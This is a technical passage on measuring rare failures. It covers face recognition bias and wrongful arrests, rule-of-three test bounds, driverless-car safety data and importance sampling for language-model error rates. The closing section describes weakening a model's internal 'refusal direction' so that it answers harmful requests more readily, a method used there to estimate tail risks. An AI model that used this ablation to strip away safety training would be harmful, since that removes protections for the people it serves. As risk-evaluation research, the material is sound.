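NIST still tests for these differences. Its *FRTE Demographics*, with a table last updated in March 2025, compares algorithms across five regions of birth, five age groups and two sexes. Each algorithm's threshold gives about one false match per 33,000 comparisons overall. In *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026) showed that one algorithm departed from its target among men aged 20 to 35. It falsely matched two men born in Poland about once in 24,000 comparisons and two born in Ghana about once in 1,550, or 15 times as often.

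### Searches of large databases

A one-to-many search compares a photo with everyone in a database, called a gallery, so even a tiny false match rate can add up. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* gives the formula for software that compares the photo with each of N people separately:

chance of at least one false match = 1 − (1 − false match rate)^N.

At one false match per million comparisons, searching a gallery of a million people that does not include the person in the photo has a 63% chance of producing at least one false match. The calculation is the same as for the agent's chance of a bad day. Some algorithms work differently and keep the chance of a false match per search steady as the gallery grows, so testers have to measure it directly.

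The formula shows that a very low false match rate can still produce frequent errors in large searches, which weakens a common defence of facial recognition. Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* cites an example with a false match rate of 0.1% for black women, ten times the rate for white men, and stresses that both rates are very low. That is a fair point for a one-to-one check. But if a system with those rates searched 1,000 people from the same group as the person in the photo, the chance of a false match would be 63% for a black woman and about 10% for a white man. An operator would use a stricter threshold for searches, which lowers both rates but may not close the gap.

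In its current search test, NIST uses photos of 654,431 people and a gallery of 349,746, divided into eight groups by sex and region of birth. It gives examples in which the false positive rate is about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for European women, and about 19 times as high for West African women. In another example, the gap is no more than threefold.

NIST warns that these figures do not carry over to other galleries, because a group with more people in the gallery has more chances of a false match. Its gallery contained 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women. If false matches occurred only within a group and the software compared people one at a time, the false match rate per person in the gallery would be about 60 times higher for East Asian women than for Eastern European women, and about 50 times higher for West African women.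 Most of the difference between 200 and 19 would then come from the make-up of the gallery.

In 2019, Grother and colleagues detected no difference in false positives between groups for some highly accurate search algorithms, so large gaps are not inevitable. They advise system owners to use their own images to measure the algorithm they run.

### From a false match to a wrongful arrest

Police investigators often search without a threshold. The software then returns a fixed number of candidates, say 50, even if the culprit is not in the gallery. Every search for an absent person produces false candidates, whatever group that person belongs to, so Grother and colleagues think the algorithm's differences in false positive rates don't matter in this use. The outcome depends on how well people judge the candidates, and the research Grother and colleagues cite finds that people vary in this skill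 and are often poor at it.

Even with accurate software, if the culprit is in the gallery in only half of all searches, at least half of the top-ranked candidates are innocent. Police images are also often worse than the ones NIST used in 2019, which included no surveillance video. Grother shows that very low resolution can produce high similarity scores for images of two different people.

Police in Fargo, North Dakota, had video of a woman using a fake military ID to withdraw money from banks. Thubron's *Grandmother spent six months in jail after AI facial recognition misidentified her* reports that face recognition software identified the woman as Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee. An investigator then compared the suspect with Lipps's driving licence and social media photos and concluded that the face, build and hairstyle matched. Biometric Update's *US woman jailed 5 months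 after facial recognition mismatch, lax police work* reports that Fargo police signed an affidavit based on the match.

US Marshals arrested Lipps at gunpoint in July 2025. She spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail before officers took her to North Dakota. She left jail on Christmas Eve, after bank records showed she was in Tennessee at the time of the fraud. Because she could not pay her bills from jail, she lost her home, her car and her dog. She is now suing (McConvey, 2026, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*).

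The investigator's finding that Lipps looked like the suspect added little evidence, because the software had already selected Lipps for that resemblance.

A photo lineup can fail in the same way. Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026) describes how face recognition software flagged Jalil Richardson as an "85 percent match" for a man selling a stolen car in Jacksonville. Richardson lived 400 miles away, and his time cards showed he was at work. The only other investigative step Reason identifies was a lineup shown to the witness and his brother. Richardson spent 86 days in custody before prosecutors dropped the charges. The sheriff's office denies that face recognition was the deciding factor.

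In a lawsuit over another Florida arrest, the ACLU, a civil liberties group, explains why such lineups mislead. The face recognition search selects someone who resembles the culprit. Police then fill the rest of the lineup with people who resemble that person, not the culprit, so an innocent candidate is likely to look most like the man the witness saw. NIST states that similarity scores are not probabilities, so a score of "85 percent" does not mean an 85% chance that Richardson was the man in the video.

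Time cards and bank records are better checks because they do not depend on anyone's appearance. Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*, an opinion piece, proposes asking what independent evidence would remain without the algorithm's suggestion. Courts may be moving toward requiring such evidence. In November 2026, ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* reported that a federal judge in Kentucky had ruled that the constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The complaint says that the police department's own policy already treated matches only as leads, so a written rule may not be enough.

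The ACLU has identified at least 15 people arrested in the United States since 2019 after false matches. Nobody can calculate an error rate from this count without the number of searches. Even with good records, the error rate depends on the denominator. Eurasia Review cites a police trial in Western Australia that scanned 905,000 faces and produced 209 alerts, eight of them wrong. The errors were 0.0009% of scans but 3.8% of alerts, and an officer about to stop somebody needs the second figure.

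### Six errors in 300 tests

NIST can compare groups because it has millions of images. A company testing its own system may have only a few hundred cases from a small group. If 6 of 300 tests produce errors, the estimated error rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 4.3%. A group with a true rate of 1% would produce six or more errors about 8% of the time, so the result is weak evidence that the group's true rate is above 1%. Halving the width of the interval takes roughly four times as many tests.

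Rarer errors are even harder to measure. If testers had made 300 independent comparisons of Polish men and 300 of Ghanaian men with the algorithm in Grother's talk, they would have had about an 81% chance of seeing no false matches and missing the fifteenfold gap.

Dividing people by several traits at once makes each group smaller and creates more chances for a false alarm. NIST's five regions, five age groups and two sexes give 50 groups. If a company spread 15,000 tests evenly among them, each would get 300. If the true error rate were 2% in every group, the best group would typically have about one error and the worst about 12 by chance alone, so the worst would appear to fail 12 times as often. If the company ran a significance test on each group at the usual 5% level, it would have about a 92% chance of at least one false finding. Stricter significance tests reduce that risk, but they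 also miss more real differences.

Three methods help, and each has a price:

- **Stratified sampling** sets the number of tests for each group in advance. A group that makes up 1% of users would get about 150 of 15,000 random tests, but testers can choose to give it 3,000. They then have to reweight the results to estimate the overall rate. If the group's error rate is 2% and everyone else's is 0.5%, the true overall rate is about 0.5%, but an unweighted test with half its cases from the small group would report 1.25%. The extra cases must also resemble the group's real use.
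- **Partial pooling** moves each group's estimate towards the overall rate, and moves small groups furthest. One simple version gives the group's own result a weight of n / (n + k), where n is the number of tests and k is larger when groups tend to be alike. With k = 300 and an overall rate of 1%, the group with 6 errors in 300 gets an estimate of 1.5%. This reduces noise, but it can hide a real problem: a group with 3 errors in 30 tests falls from 10% to 1.8%. Grother and colleagues suggest mixed-effects models, which pool in a similar way, for unbalanced data.
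- **Worst-group reporting** gives the highest error rate in any group, so a good average can't hide it. With many small groups, however, the worst result is often just the unluckiest. Testers can use half the data to find the worst group and the other half to estimate its rate.

A ratio of the worst rate to the best also creates a bad incentive. If two groups have error rates of 4% and 1%, a developer can halve the ratio by raising the lower rate to 2%, without improving results for either group. One of NIST's summary measures divides the worst rate by the geometric mean of all the rates. It is undefined if any group has no errors, because the geometric mean is then zero. Publishing the number of tests, the number of errors and an interval for every group avoids both problems. Developers can also publish pooled estimates beside the raw results, so that readers can see how much the pooling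 changed each rate.

### Reporting severity by group

Equal error rates do not mean equal harm. Suppose that police check two groups a million times each with face recognition, and that both have 1,000 false matches:

| Outcome | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared within minutes | 950 | 950 |
| Held for up to a day | 50 | 45 |
| Jailed for longer | 0 | 5 |
| Total days in jail among those held longer | 0 | 430 |

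The ratio of false match rates is 1, and the same share of false matches is cleared within minutes in each group. Yet all five people who spent weeks in jail came from group B. Its members may find it harder to prove an alibi or pay bail, or investigators may check their cases less carefully. A test of the algorithm alone would not reveal the difference in jail time or its causes.

A report by group should therefore give each group's exposure, its number of failures at each level of severity, and its total harm in a unit such as days in jail. Averages are a poor substitute because they can make serious harm look minor. The 430 days, for example, come to less than half a day per false match in group B.

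Five events are too few to prove that the groups face different risks. Even if the risks were equal, all five would fall on the same group one time in 16. But an operator shouldn't wait for a dozen more people to be jailed before acting. It can investigate each case now, find the check that failed and look for near misses, such as warrants that a supervisor refused to approve. Group A's zero doesn't prove that the group is safe. A million checks without a long detention only set an upper limit on the risk, and a group with 300 checks could also have no long detentions despite a far higher risk.

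## How much failure-free testing supports a claim of rarity

A test that finds no failures, like the million face checks without a long detention, sets only an upper limit on the failure rate. The limit falls as the number of clean trials grows. For a failure that may happen once in a million uses, the number of trials needed is large but feasible. For much rarer failures, the number soon exceeds what a developer could run before release.

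### The rule of three

Suppose testers give the AI agent n tasks and it makes no wrongful deletion. As before, the chance of this clean result is (1 − p)^n, where p is the failure rate per task. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance exactly 5%. At any higher rate, a clean test would be even less likely. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

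When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It assumes that the test tasks are independent and representative of real use.

| Claim about the agent | Tolerable rate | Clean tasks needed | Time at 1 million tasks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One deletion per million tasks | 1 per million | 3 million | 3 days |
| One deletion a year | 2.7 per billion | 1.1 billion | 3 years |
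| 10% chance of any deletion in a year | 3 per 10 billion | 10 billion | 27 years |

To support a limit of one failure a year, then, the agent has to run for three years without one.

The true rate could be far lower than the bound. An agent can also meet the limit and still be likely to fail the test. For example, an agent that deletes data once in 2 million tasks meets a limit of one per million, but it would get through 3 million tasks without a deletion only 22% of the time. To pass 95% of the time, an agent would need a deletion rate nearly 60 times lower than the limit.

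The attachment detector has the same problem. Testing it on 300 malicious attachments with no misses would support its limit of one miss per 100, and would take three days instead of the 30 in the measurement plan. But a detector with a true miss rate of 0.5% would pass this test only 22% of the time. It would pass the planned test, which allows 20 misses in 3,000 attachments, 92% of the time.

### One or two failures

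If the test produces failures, a larger number replaces the 3. For one failure, that number is the expected number of failures, m, at which the chance of seeing at most one is 5%. Solving (1 + m) × e^(−m) = 0.05 gives m ≈ 4.7, and the same method gives 6.3 for two failures. To support a limit of one deletion per million tasks, the test must cover 4.7 million tasks if the agent makes one deletion, or 6.3 million if it makes two.

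Testers have to choose the allowed number of failures before they start. Suppose they plan for 3 million clean tasks, see one deletion, and decide to continue to 4.7 million. An agent whose true rate is one deletion per million tasks can now pass at either point, which raises its overall chance of passing from 5% to about 8%. If the testers are willing to extend the test again after a second deletion, that chance rises to about 9%.

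### A million years of testing

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) considered flight software whose chance of failure on a 10-hour flight must be one in a billion. Such software fails on average once in 10 billion hours, so a test of one copy would run for about 1.1 million years, on average, before the first failure. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would be 114 years.

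Those figures are average waiting times, a weaker standard than a 95% bound. By the rule of three, the software would have to run for 30 billion hours without a failure to meet that bound, which would take about 340 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

They make an exception for systems that receive few inputs in use and that engineers can test quickly. If a flight involves fewer inputs, each input can have a higher chance of failure without breaking the limit for the whole flight, and a higher rate takes fewer tests to check. Suppose each test takes a tenth of a second and the requirement is still one failure in a billion 10-hour missions:

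| Inputs received in use | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 32 years |
| 1 per day | 1.3 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

Butler and Finelli warn that the table is optimistic. A flight control system receives ten or more inputs per second, and engineers can do little to slow it down. Systems with fewer inputs usually take longer to process each one. The tester also has to check every answer, which often takes longer than producing it.

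The exception fits an AI agent better than an autopilot. The agent's tasks are separate, so a developer can run thousands at once in copies of a customer's working environment. If each task takes five minutes and costs ten cents, running 3 million tasks on 1,000 parallel copies takes about ten days and costs $300,000.

Running tests in parallel saves time but does not reduce the number of tasks. On the same assumptions, the 1.1 billion tasks needed to support a limit of one deletion a year would take ten years on 1,000 copies and cost $110 million. The 10 billion tasks needed for the strictest limit would cost $1 billion. A developer can lower these totals by testing failure-prone inputs more heavily and then correcting the results for that emphasis.

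A narrow claim about a low-volume use requires much less testing. Suppose a customer uses the agent only for 100 database migrations a year and accepts a 1% chance of a wrongful deletion in that year. The tolerable rate is about one per 10,000 migrations, so 30,000 clean simulated migrations would support the claim. If each migration takes half an hour, 100 copies of the agent running in parallel would finish in about six days. The hard part is making the simulated databases resemble the customer's own.

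### Diminishing returns from debugging

When a test reveals a fault, engineers normally fix it and continue testing. Littlewood and Strigini examined how much this improves reliability, using failure data from the testing of a command and control system. The estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold while total running time rose nearly twelvefold. The estimate was 289 units after 40 failures and 6,380 units of running time, and 1,054 units after 130 failures and 74,364 units of running time.

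The likely reason is that faults differ greatly in how often they cause failures. Engineers find and remove the faults that cause frequent failures first. Each remaining fault takes longer to find, and removing it reduces the failure rate by less. This evidence comes from one system and one statistical model, but Littlewood and Strigini write that they saw the same pattern consistently in their own work.

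Butler and Finelli extrapolated a similar trend to the aircraft requirement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input was 98% after engineers removed one bug and 0.08% after they removed six. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. An extrapolation this long is unreliable, but with any realistic correction the requirement would still be far from achievable.

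### What a clean record predicts

A customer may care less about an upper bound than about what will happen next. A Bayesian analysis answers that question directly. The assessor starts with a prior, a set of beliefs about the failure rate expressed as probabilities, and updates it with the test results. Littlewood and Strigini worked out the case of an assessor who starts with a particular form of complete ignorance. After a clean period of length s, the chance that the system also gets through a further period of length t is

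s / (s + t).

If t equals s, the chance is one half, so after 3 million clean tasks the agent has an even chance of completing another 3 million without a deletion. Its chance of getting through the next day's million tasks is 75%, but its chance of getting through the next year's 365 million is less than 1%.

The agent would need a clean record of nine years to have a 90% chance of a clean year. The rule of three gave 27 years for a similar requirement because it requires 95% confidence that the rate itself is low enough, while the Bayesian formula averages over all the rates the agent might have. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the two approaches generally agree to within a factor of ten unless the assessor starts with very strong beliefs.

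Strong prior beliefs can shorten the test, but then the conclusion comes mostly from those beliefs. For example, suppose an assessor wants to conclude that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, but will test it for only a thousand. The assessor would have to believe this before the test begins.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Few assessors could justify a complete prior, with a probability for every possible failure rate. Statisticians later developed conservative Bayesian inference, in which an assessor states only a limited belief and assumes the worst about everything else. A simple version has three steps:

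1. State a confidence c that the failure rate is no higher than some low value a, which is below the tolerable rate p.
2. Assume the least favourable rates consistent with that statement. If the belief is right, the rate is exactly a. If it is wrong, the rate is just above p, where the system is unacceptable but has the best chance of passing the test.
3. Update on n clean trials. The confidence that the system meets the limit is then at least

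c × (1 − a)^n / [c × (1 − a)^n + (1 − c) × (1 − p)^n].

Suppose the agent's limit is one deletion per million tasks, and the prior belief is that its rate is at most one per 10 million. To end with 95% confidence in the limit, the assessor needs:

| Confidence before the test | Clean tasks needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.7 million |
| 50% | 3.3 million |
| 90% | 830,000 |
| 95% | None |

An assessor who is only 50% confident in the claim before testing needs as much testing as the rule of three requires. Starting at 90% confidence reduces that amount by almost three-quarters, and starting at 95% removes the need for testing. The evidence for that initial confidence therefore needs as much scrutiny as the test results.

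A developer might base its confidence on its record with earlier agents. Littlewood and Strigini show that, for an assessor who starts out ignorant of how well a development process works, if all k earlier products met a target, the chance that the next one will is (k + 1) / (k + 2). A 90% chance therefore requires eight successful products. In this example, the developer would have to show that each of eight earlier agents had a failure rate of at most one per 10 million tasks. By the rule of three, that takes 30 million tasks without a failure for each agent.

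The formula also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, but Littlewood and Strigini say that no convincing measure of similarity exists for software. This objection is serious for a new language model, which may differ from its predecessor in training data, tools and the tasks people give it. Engineers could get better evidence from a part of the system they can analyse separately, such as a permission check that blocks deletions, though such a check helps less if it tends to fail on the same tasks as the agent.

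Another response is to avoid needing such a low failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines that prohibit assuming safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it appears. Plants therefore also use separate safety mechanisms. Similarly, the agent's operator could keep backups that the agent cannot change, so that a wrongful deletion is usually recoverable.

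### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are a good test of this pessimism because their operators have now logged a great many miles. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, concluded that test-driving alone could not demonstrate safety in terms of deaths and injuries. By one of their calculations, quoted in Smith's *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian* (2018), a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that the cars cause no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. This is another application of the rule of three. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

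By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. In an update of 24 September 2026, Waymo (2026) compared their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault:

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
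| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Death alone | Not published | Not compared | Unknown |

A few failures are enough for a comparison when the benchmark predicts dozens, as in the third row. Waymo's percentages imply about three serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. With three events, the numerator of the bound is 7.8, so the upper bound is about 0.03 serious crashes per million miles, a seventh of the human rate.

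Fatal crashes are so rare that Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles to detect a significant difference in their rate, and it includes them in the category of serious injuries. Its total mileage is close to RAND's 275 million, but those miles were not free of deaths. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a September 2025 crash in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit them.

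The Waymo car may have done nothing wrong, but this death still belongs in a benchmark that includes every death. If it were the only death, the upper bound would be about 1.7 per 100 million miles, higher than RAND's figure for the human rate. The fleet would need about 435 million miles, with no further deaths, to support the claim.

Waymo also cannot work out its death rate from its rate of milder crashes. By its own figures, about 6% of human drivers' injury crashes were serious, compared with less than 2% of Waymo's. Applying the human proportion to Waymo's injury crashes would have predicted more than three times as many serious crashes as occurred. For another system, the same method could predict too few.

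An independent study supports the results for the more common crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, describes it in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The overall difference ranged from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Researchers could not calculate rates for other companies because the law requires companies to report crashes but not miles.

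According to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), some critics object that the human average in Waymo's comparison includes old cars and distracted drivers. Waymo replies that the average is the right baseline for measuring the effect on today's roads, and that mileage data for narrower groups of drivers are lacking. The comparison helps estimate the effect of replacing average drivers, but it does not show that the cars are safer than an attentive person in a new car.

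Infobae also reports that Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, objects that aggregate safety figures can serve as publicity that plays down unusual cases. This is the more important criticism for rare failures. In May 2026, Waymo paused its freeway service to fix problems around construction sites. Its human-driver benchmarks exclude freeways, so a favourable average on other roads is little help in judging that hazard.

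The record shows that a company can collect this much evidence, but it is consistent with Kalra and Paddock's claim that companies could not do so before release. Waymo opened its service to the public in 2020, and most of the statistical evidence about serious crashes came later, from trips with the public. To decide whether a new version is ready, Waymo uses a safety case, which is a structured argument supported by evidence.

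Cars are also an easier case than aircraft. At 25 miles an hour, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about 2.7 deaths per 10 million hours. Butler and Finelli would class that rate as moderate reliability, and their requirement for aircraft is about 2,700 times stricter.

### Repeated and unrepresentative trials

Similar test tasks can provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. Suppose a developer writes 3,000 task templates and runs each one 1,000 times with different names and dates, for a total of 3 million tasks. If the template alone determines whether the agent deletes data, the test has only 3,000 independent trials, and the bound on the failure rate is one per thousand. If the names and dates matter too, the bound is between one per thousand and one per million.

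A test with no failures can't show whether failures cluster by template, so it is more cautious to count each template as one test.

The mix of tasks matters just as much. In an earlier example, one task in a thousand touched a live database, and all the deletions happened in those tasks. A representative sample of 3 million tasks would include 3,000 of them. If none led to a deletion, the bound would be one deletion per thousand database tasks. Multiplying this by their share of use gives one per million tasks overall. If the test contained only 1,500 database tasks, the bound would double to two per million, and if it contained none, the 3 million clean results would support no limit on the deletion rate.

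An operator that knows the true mix can correct for such an imbalance, but it often has to predict how customers will use a new product. Littlewood and Strigini write that engineers cannot test a program in one environment and then calculate its reliability in another, but they cite industrial projects in which a realistic choice of test cases led to predictions that later use confirmed.

### Evidence after an update

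A failure-free record applies only to the version that produced it, because changing the model, its instructions or its tools may change the failure rate. Suppose the operator updates the agent every two weeks. Each version then handles 14 million tasks, so even a perfect record supports a bound of only about one deletion per 5 million tasks for the current version, no matter how many years the service has run.

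Pooling the versions would give a much lower bound, about one failure per 120 million tasks after a year of failure-free operation with 26 versions. But this bounds the average rate over the year, and the newest version could be much worse than the average. Waymo also pools its software releases, because dividing the miles among them would leave too few for each. It argues that recent releases account for a growing share of the total, and it evaluates each new release separately before using it.

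Fixing a fault is also an update, so if testers find a deletion after 2 million tasks and correct its cause, they can't just drop the failure from the count and continue to 3 million. Littlewood and Strigini note that most models of debugging assume that fixes work, but that a bad fix can make a system worse by any amount. They cite evidence that some large systems eventually reach a point where the next fix is as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

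Starting again from zero after every small change would be wasteful, and the conservative method can reduce the testing needed. If an assessor can justify 90% confidence that the updated agent deletes data at most once in 10 million tasks, 830,000 clean tasks are enough to restore 95% confidence that it does so at most once in a million. The assessor might be able to justify that 90% confidence if the update only corrects a spelling in a menu. A new language model would require much stronger evidence, because it can behave differently on any task.

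### When the judge is wrong

All these calculations assume that somebody recognises every failure. Suppose the judge (the person or program that labels the test results) wrongly flags one harmless output in 1,000. If the true failure rate is one per million, a million outputs contain about one real failure and produce about 1,000 false reports. A test of 3 million tasks would produce about 3,000 false reports, and checking them at five minutes each would take 250 hours. Checking the false reports from the test of 1.1 billion tasks would take about 91,000 hours, more than 40 years of full-time work for one person.

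Missed failures are more dangerous because a clean report doesn't reveal them. If the judge catches only a share r of real failures, the bound rises from 3/n to 3/(r × n). A judge that catches 80% raises the number of clean tasks needed from 3 million to 3.75 million, and one that catches half raises it to 6 million. Testers can estimate r by planting known failures among the outputs. If the judge catches all of 30 planted failures, r is probably at least 90%, but only for failures like those.

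Even trained researchers have to make debatable decisions about which crashes count. In the IIHS study, they read reports of 736 crashes on public roads and judged that only 22% were serious enough for a reasonable person to report to the police.

For the agent, a simple program can search the command log for deletions and count every task without one as failure-free. If one task in 100 involves a deletion, a million tasks leave 10,000 for the judge to examine. At the same error rate, the judge would make about ten false reports for each real failure instead of 1,000. But the log has to be complete, because a task with an unrecorded deletion will be counted as failure-free.

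## Estimating failure rates by making failures more frequent in tests

Ordinary testing takes many tests to measure how often a rare failure happens, because nearly every test succeeds. Testers who know which inputs tend to cause failures can run those inputs far more often than customers would, then correct the estimated failure rate for the difference in frequency. People in finance and manufacturing used this method, called importance sampling, long before anyone applied it to language models.

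### Reweighting the results

In an ordinary test, inputs appear with the probability p that they have in real use. In importance sampling, the tester draws them from a different distribution q, and each failure counts in proportion to the ratio of the two:

estimated failure rate = (1/n) × sum of p(x) / q(x) over all the failures,

where n is the number of tests and x is an input that failed. If the test uses an input 1,000 times as often as customers do, a failure on that input counts as a thousandth of a failure.

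Suppose that one in 10,000 of an AI agent's tasks involves two databases with almost identical names, and that a new version of the agent deletes the wrong one in 10% of those tasks. These deletions add 0.0001 × 0.1 = 10^-5 to the agent's failure rate, or one per 100,000 tasks. A test of 1,000 ordinary tasks has a 99% chance of producing no such deletion.

Now the tester takes 500 of the 1,000 tasks from the look-alike group and 500 from everything else. About 50 tasks end in a deletion. Each deletion has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is 50 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 10^-5, which is correct. Its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is about 13% of the rate. Ordinary sampling would need about 5.6 million tasks to be as precise.

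### A region that the test misses

The same agent could have a second fault that nobody knows about. For example, it might always delete data when a task uses an obscure backup format. If one task in 100,000 uses that format, the true failure rate doubles from 10^-5 to 2 × 10^-5.

The estimate will almost certainly not change. Tasks with the obscure format can appear only among the 500 drawn from everything else, and the chance that those 500 include even one is 0.5%. In 99.5% of tests, the tester reports a rate near 10^-5 with a narrow confidence interval that usually excludes the true rate. In the other 0.5%, a single deletion with a weight of about 2 raises the estimate to about 0.002, which is 100 times too high.

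This estimate is still unbiased, because the rare overestimates balance the usual underestimates when averaged over many repetitions. But a developer who runs the test only once will probably get an underestimate. If the tester had drawn all 1,000 tasks from the look-alike group, even the average would be wrong.

The 500 tasks from everything else give only a weak upper limit on their failure rate. By the rule of three, 500 tests without a failure are consistent with a rate of up to 0.6%. The test therefore measured the failure rate precisely for one small group of tasks and added very little to what the developer knew about the rest.

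Developers can sometimes skip the other tasks because engineers have ruled out failures in them by other means, such as running them without permission to delete anything. In the earlier example, only one task in 1,000 touched a live database, so the 3,000 database tasks provided all the evidence in a test of 3 million tasks with no deletions. At ten cents a task, running only those 3,000 would cut the cost of supporting a limit of one deletion per million tasks from $300,000 to $300. The strictest limit, 3 deletions per 10 billion tasks, would take 10 million database tasks and cost $1 million instead of $1 billion. These savings depend on the permission system working as intended and on the one-in-1,000 share being right. If customers used live databases twice as often, the limit supported by the same test would be twice as high.

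### Learning where the failures are

Most developers don't know in advance which inputs will cause failures. For language models, research on this problem goes back to Wu and Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). They estimated how often a random input would make a particular word the model's top choice for the next word, and they searched for inputs that made that word more likely.

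In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to wrong answers in school mathematics. "Five nines" means 99.999% correct, or one failure per 100,000. They wrote nine problem templates with slots for names and numbers. Each template could produce about 100,000 different problems. They tested three fairly small models, sampled between 4 and 24 answers per problem from each model, and counted a failure when the majority vote was wrong or tied.

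The failures were concentrated in a few kinds of problem. In a template about juggling, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures involved the fraction 2/7 in one slot, which had 31 possible fractions. In one example, the model calculated 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24. In a template about sweetening drinks, 86% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's failures came from recipes with one part water in the ratio. The model tended to convert cups into teaspoons, which the problem did not call for.

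To find such weak spots automatically, Kim and colleagues used the cross-entropy method, which learns a sampling distribution from the failures it has already produced:

1. Start with all the values in each slot equally likely.
2. Draw a batch of problems, run the model on them and keep the failures.
3. For each slot, calculate the share of failures that involve each value. Weight the failures by p/q, so that the shares reflect the original mix of problems.
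4. Move the sampling distribution a tenth of the way towards those shares. If the batch contained no failures, leave the distribution alone.
5. After ten rounds, blend in a fixed proportion of the original distribution.
6. Estimate the failure rate by importance sampling from the blend.

The blend in step 5 is called a defensive mixture. If 10% of it comes from the original distribution, q is never less than a tenth of p, so no failure can have a weight above 10. Without that cap, one failure on a problem that the learned distribution almost never samples could dominate the estimate.

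The largest reduction in testing was for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on a template about harvesting fruit, with votes of 16 answers. Ordinary sampling would have needed 156 times as many tests to produce an equally narrow confidence interval. For other models, templates and vote sizes, the reduction ranged from none to about 17-fold. Gemini's reduction was exceptional because nearly all of its failures on that template fell on one of 540 pairs of numbers, apparently 35 × 43. With votes of four answers, its failures were more scattered and the reduction almost disappeared.

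Voting may make the method look more effective than it would be in a product. It removes occasional errors and leaves the problems that a model consistently gets wrong, which are the easiest to find by learning from past failures. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the method may work less well when the model answers only once. An agent that deletes a database acts on a single answer, so its developer shouldn't count on the larger savings.

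The method can still separate models that look equally good on an ordinary benchmark. On one template, all three models were more than 99.9% accurate with votes of 16, but their estimated failure rates were 0.025%, 0.033% and 0.061%. At these rates, the worst model would fail more than twice as often as the best.

Kim and colleagues excluded cases where failures were too rare to measure. For ten of the 27 model-template pairs, votes of eight answers produced no failures across about 100,000 problems. The lowest rate they estimated was 17 per 100,000, which is 17 times the five-nines rate in their title. The main weakness of the cross-entropy method is that it works poorly when failures are very rare, which is when testers most need it. If the early batches contain no failures, the method has nothing to learn from and continues to sample at random.

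They also had a reference rate, which they calculated using a billion draws from a store of 16 to 40 answers per problem. They counted a saving only for settings in which at least 98 of 100 repeated 99% confidence intervals contained this reference. Someone measuring an unknown rate has no reference and so can't tell which settings to discard.

### Sampling from a less safe model

The same input can also produce different outputs, because a language model normally picks each word at random from a set of probabilities. The chance that one given input produces the unwanted behaviour is its elicitation probability. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, first showed how badly a single answer measures it. They put 313 harmful requests to five models, without any tricks to get round the models' safety training:

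| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one greedy answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A greedy answer is the one a model gives when it always picks the most probable next word. In the right-hand column, many of the requests counted in Llama-3.1-8B's 74% got only a handful of harmful answers out of 10,000, and the automated judge may have mislabeled some of those. The 74% is therefore not the share of harmful requests that the model answered in normal use.

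Generating 10,000 answers to every request is slow, so Angell and colleagues made a less safe version of each model and sampled from that instead. The procedure has four steps:

1. Record the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading a text, on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones. The difference between the two averages gives a direction associated with refusing.
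2. Weaken that direction while the model is running, so that it refuses less often.
3. Bring the altered model closer to the original, either by blending the two models' word probabilities or by returning to the original model after the first few words. The cross-entropy method chooses the settings, using a tenth of the requests.
4. Sample answers from the altered model. Weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

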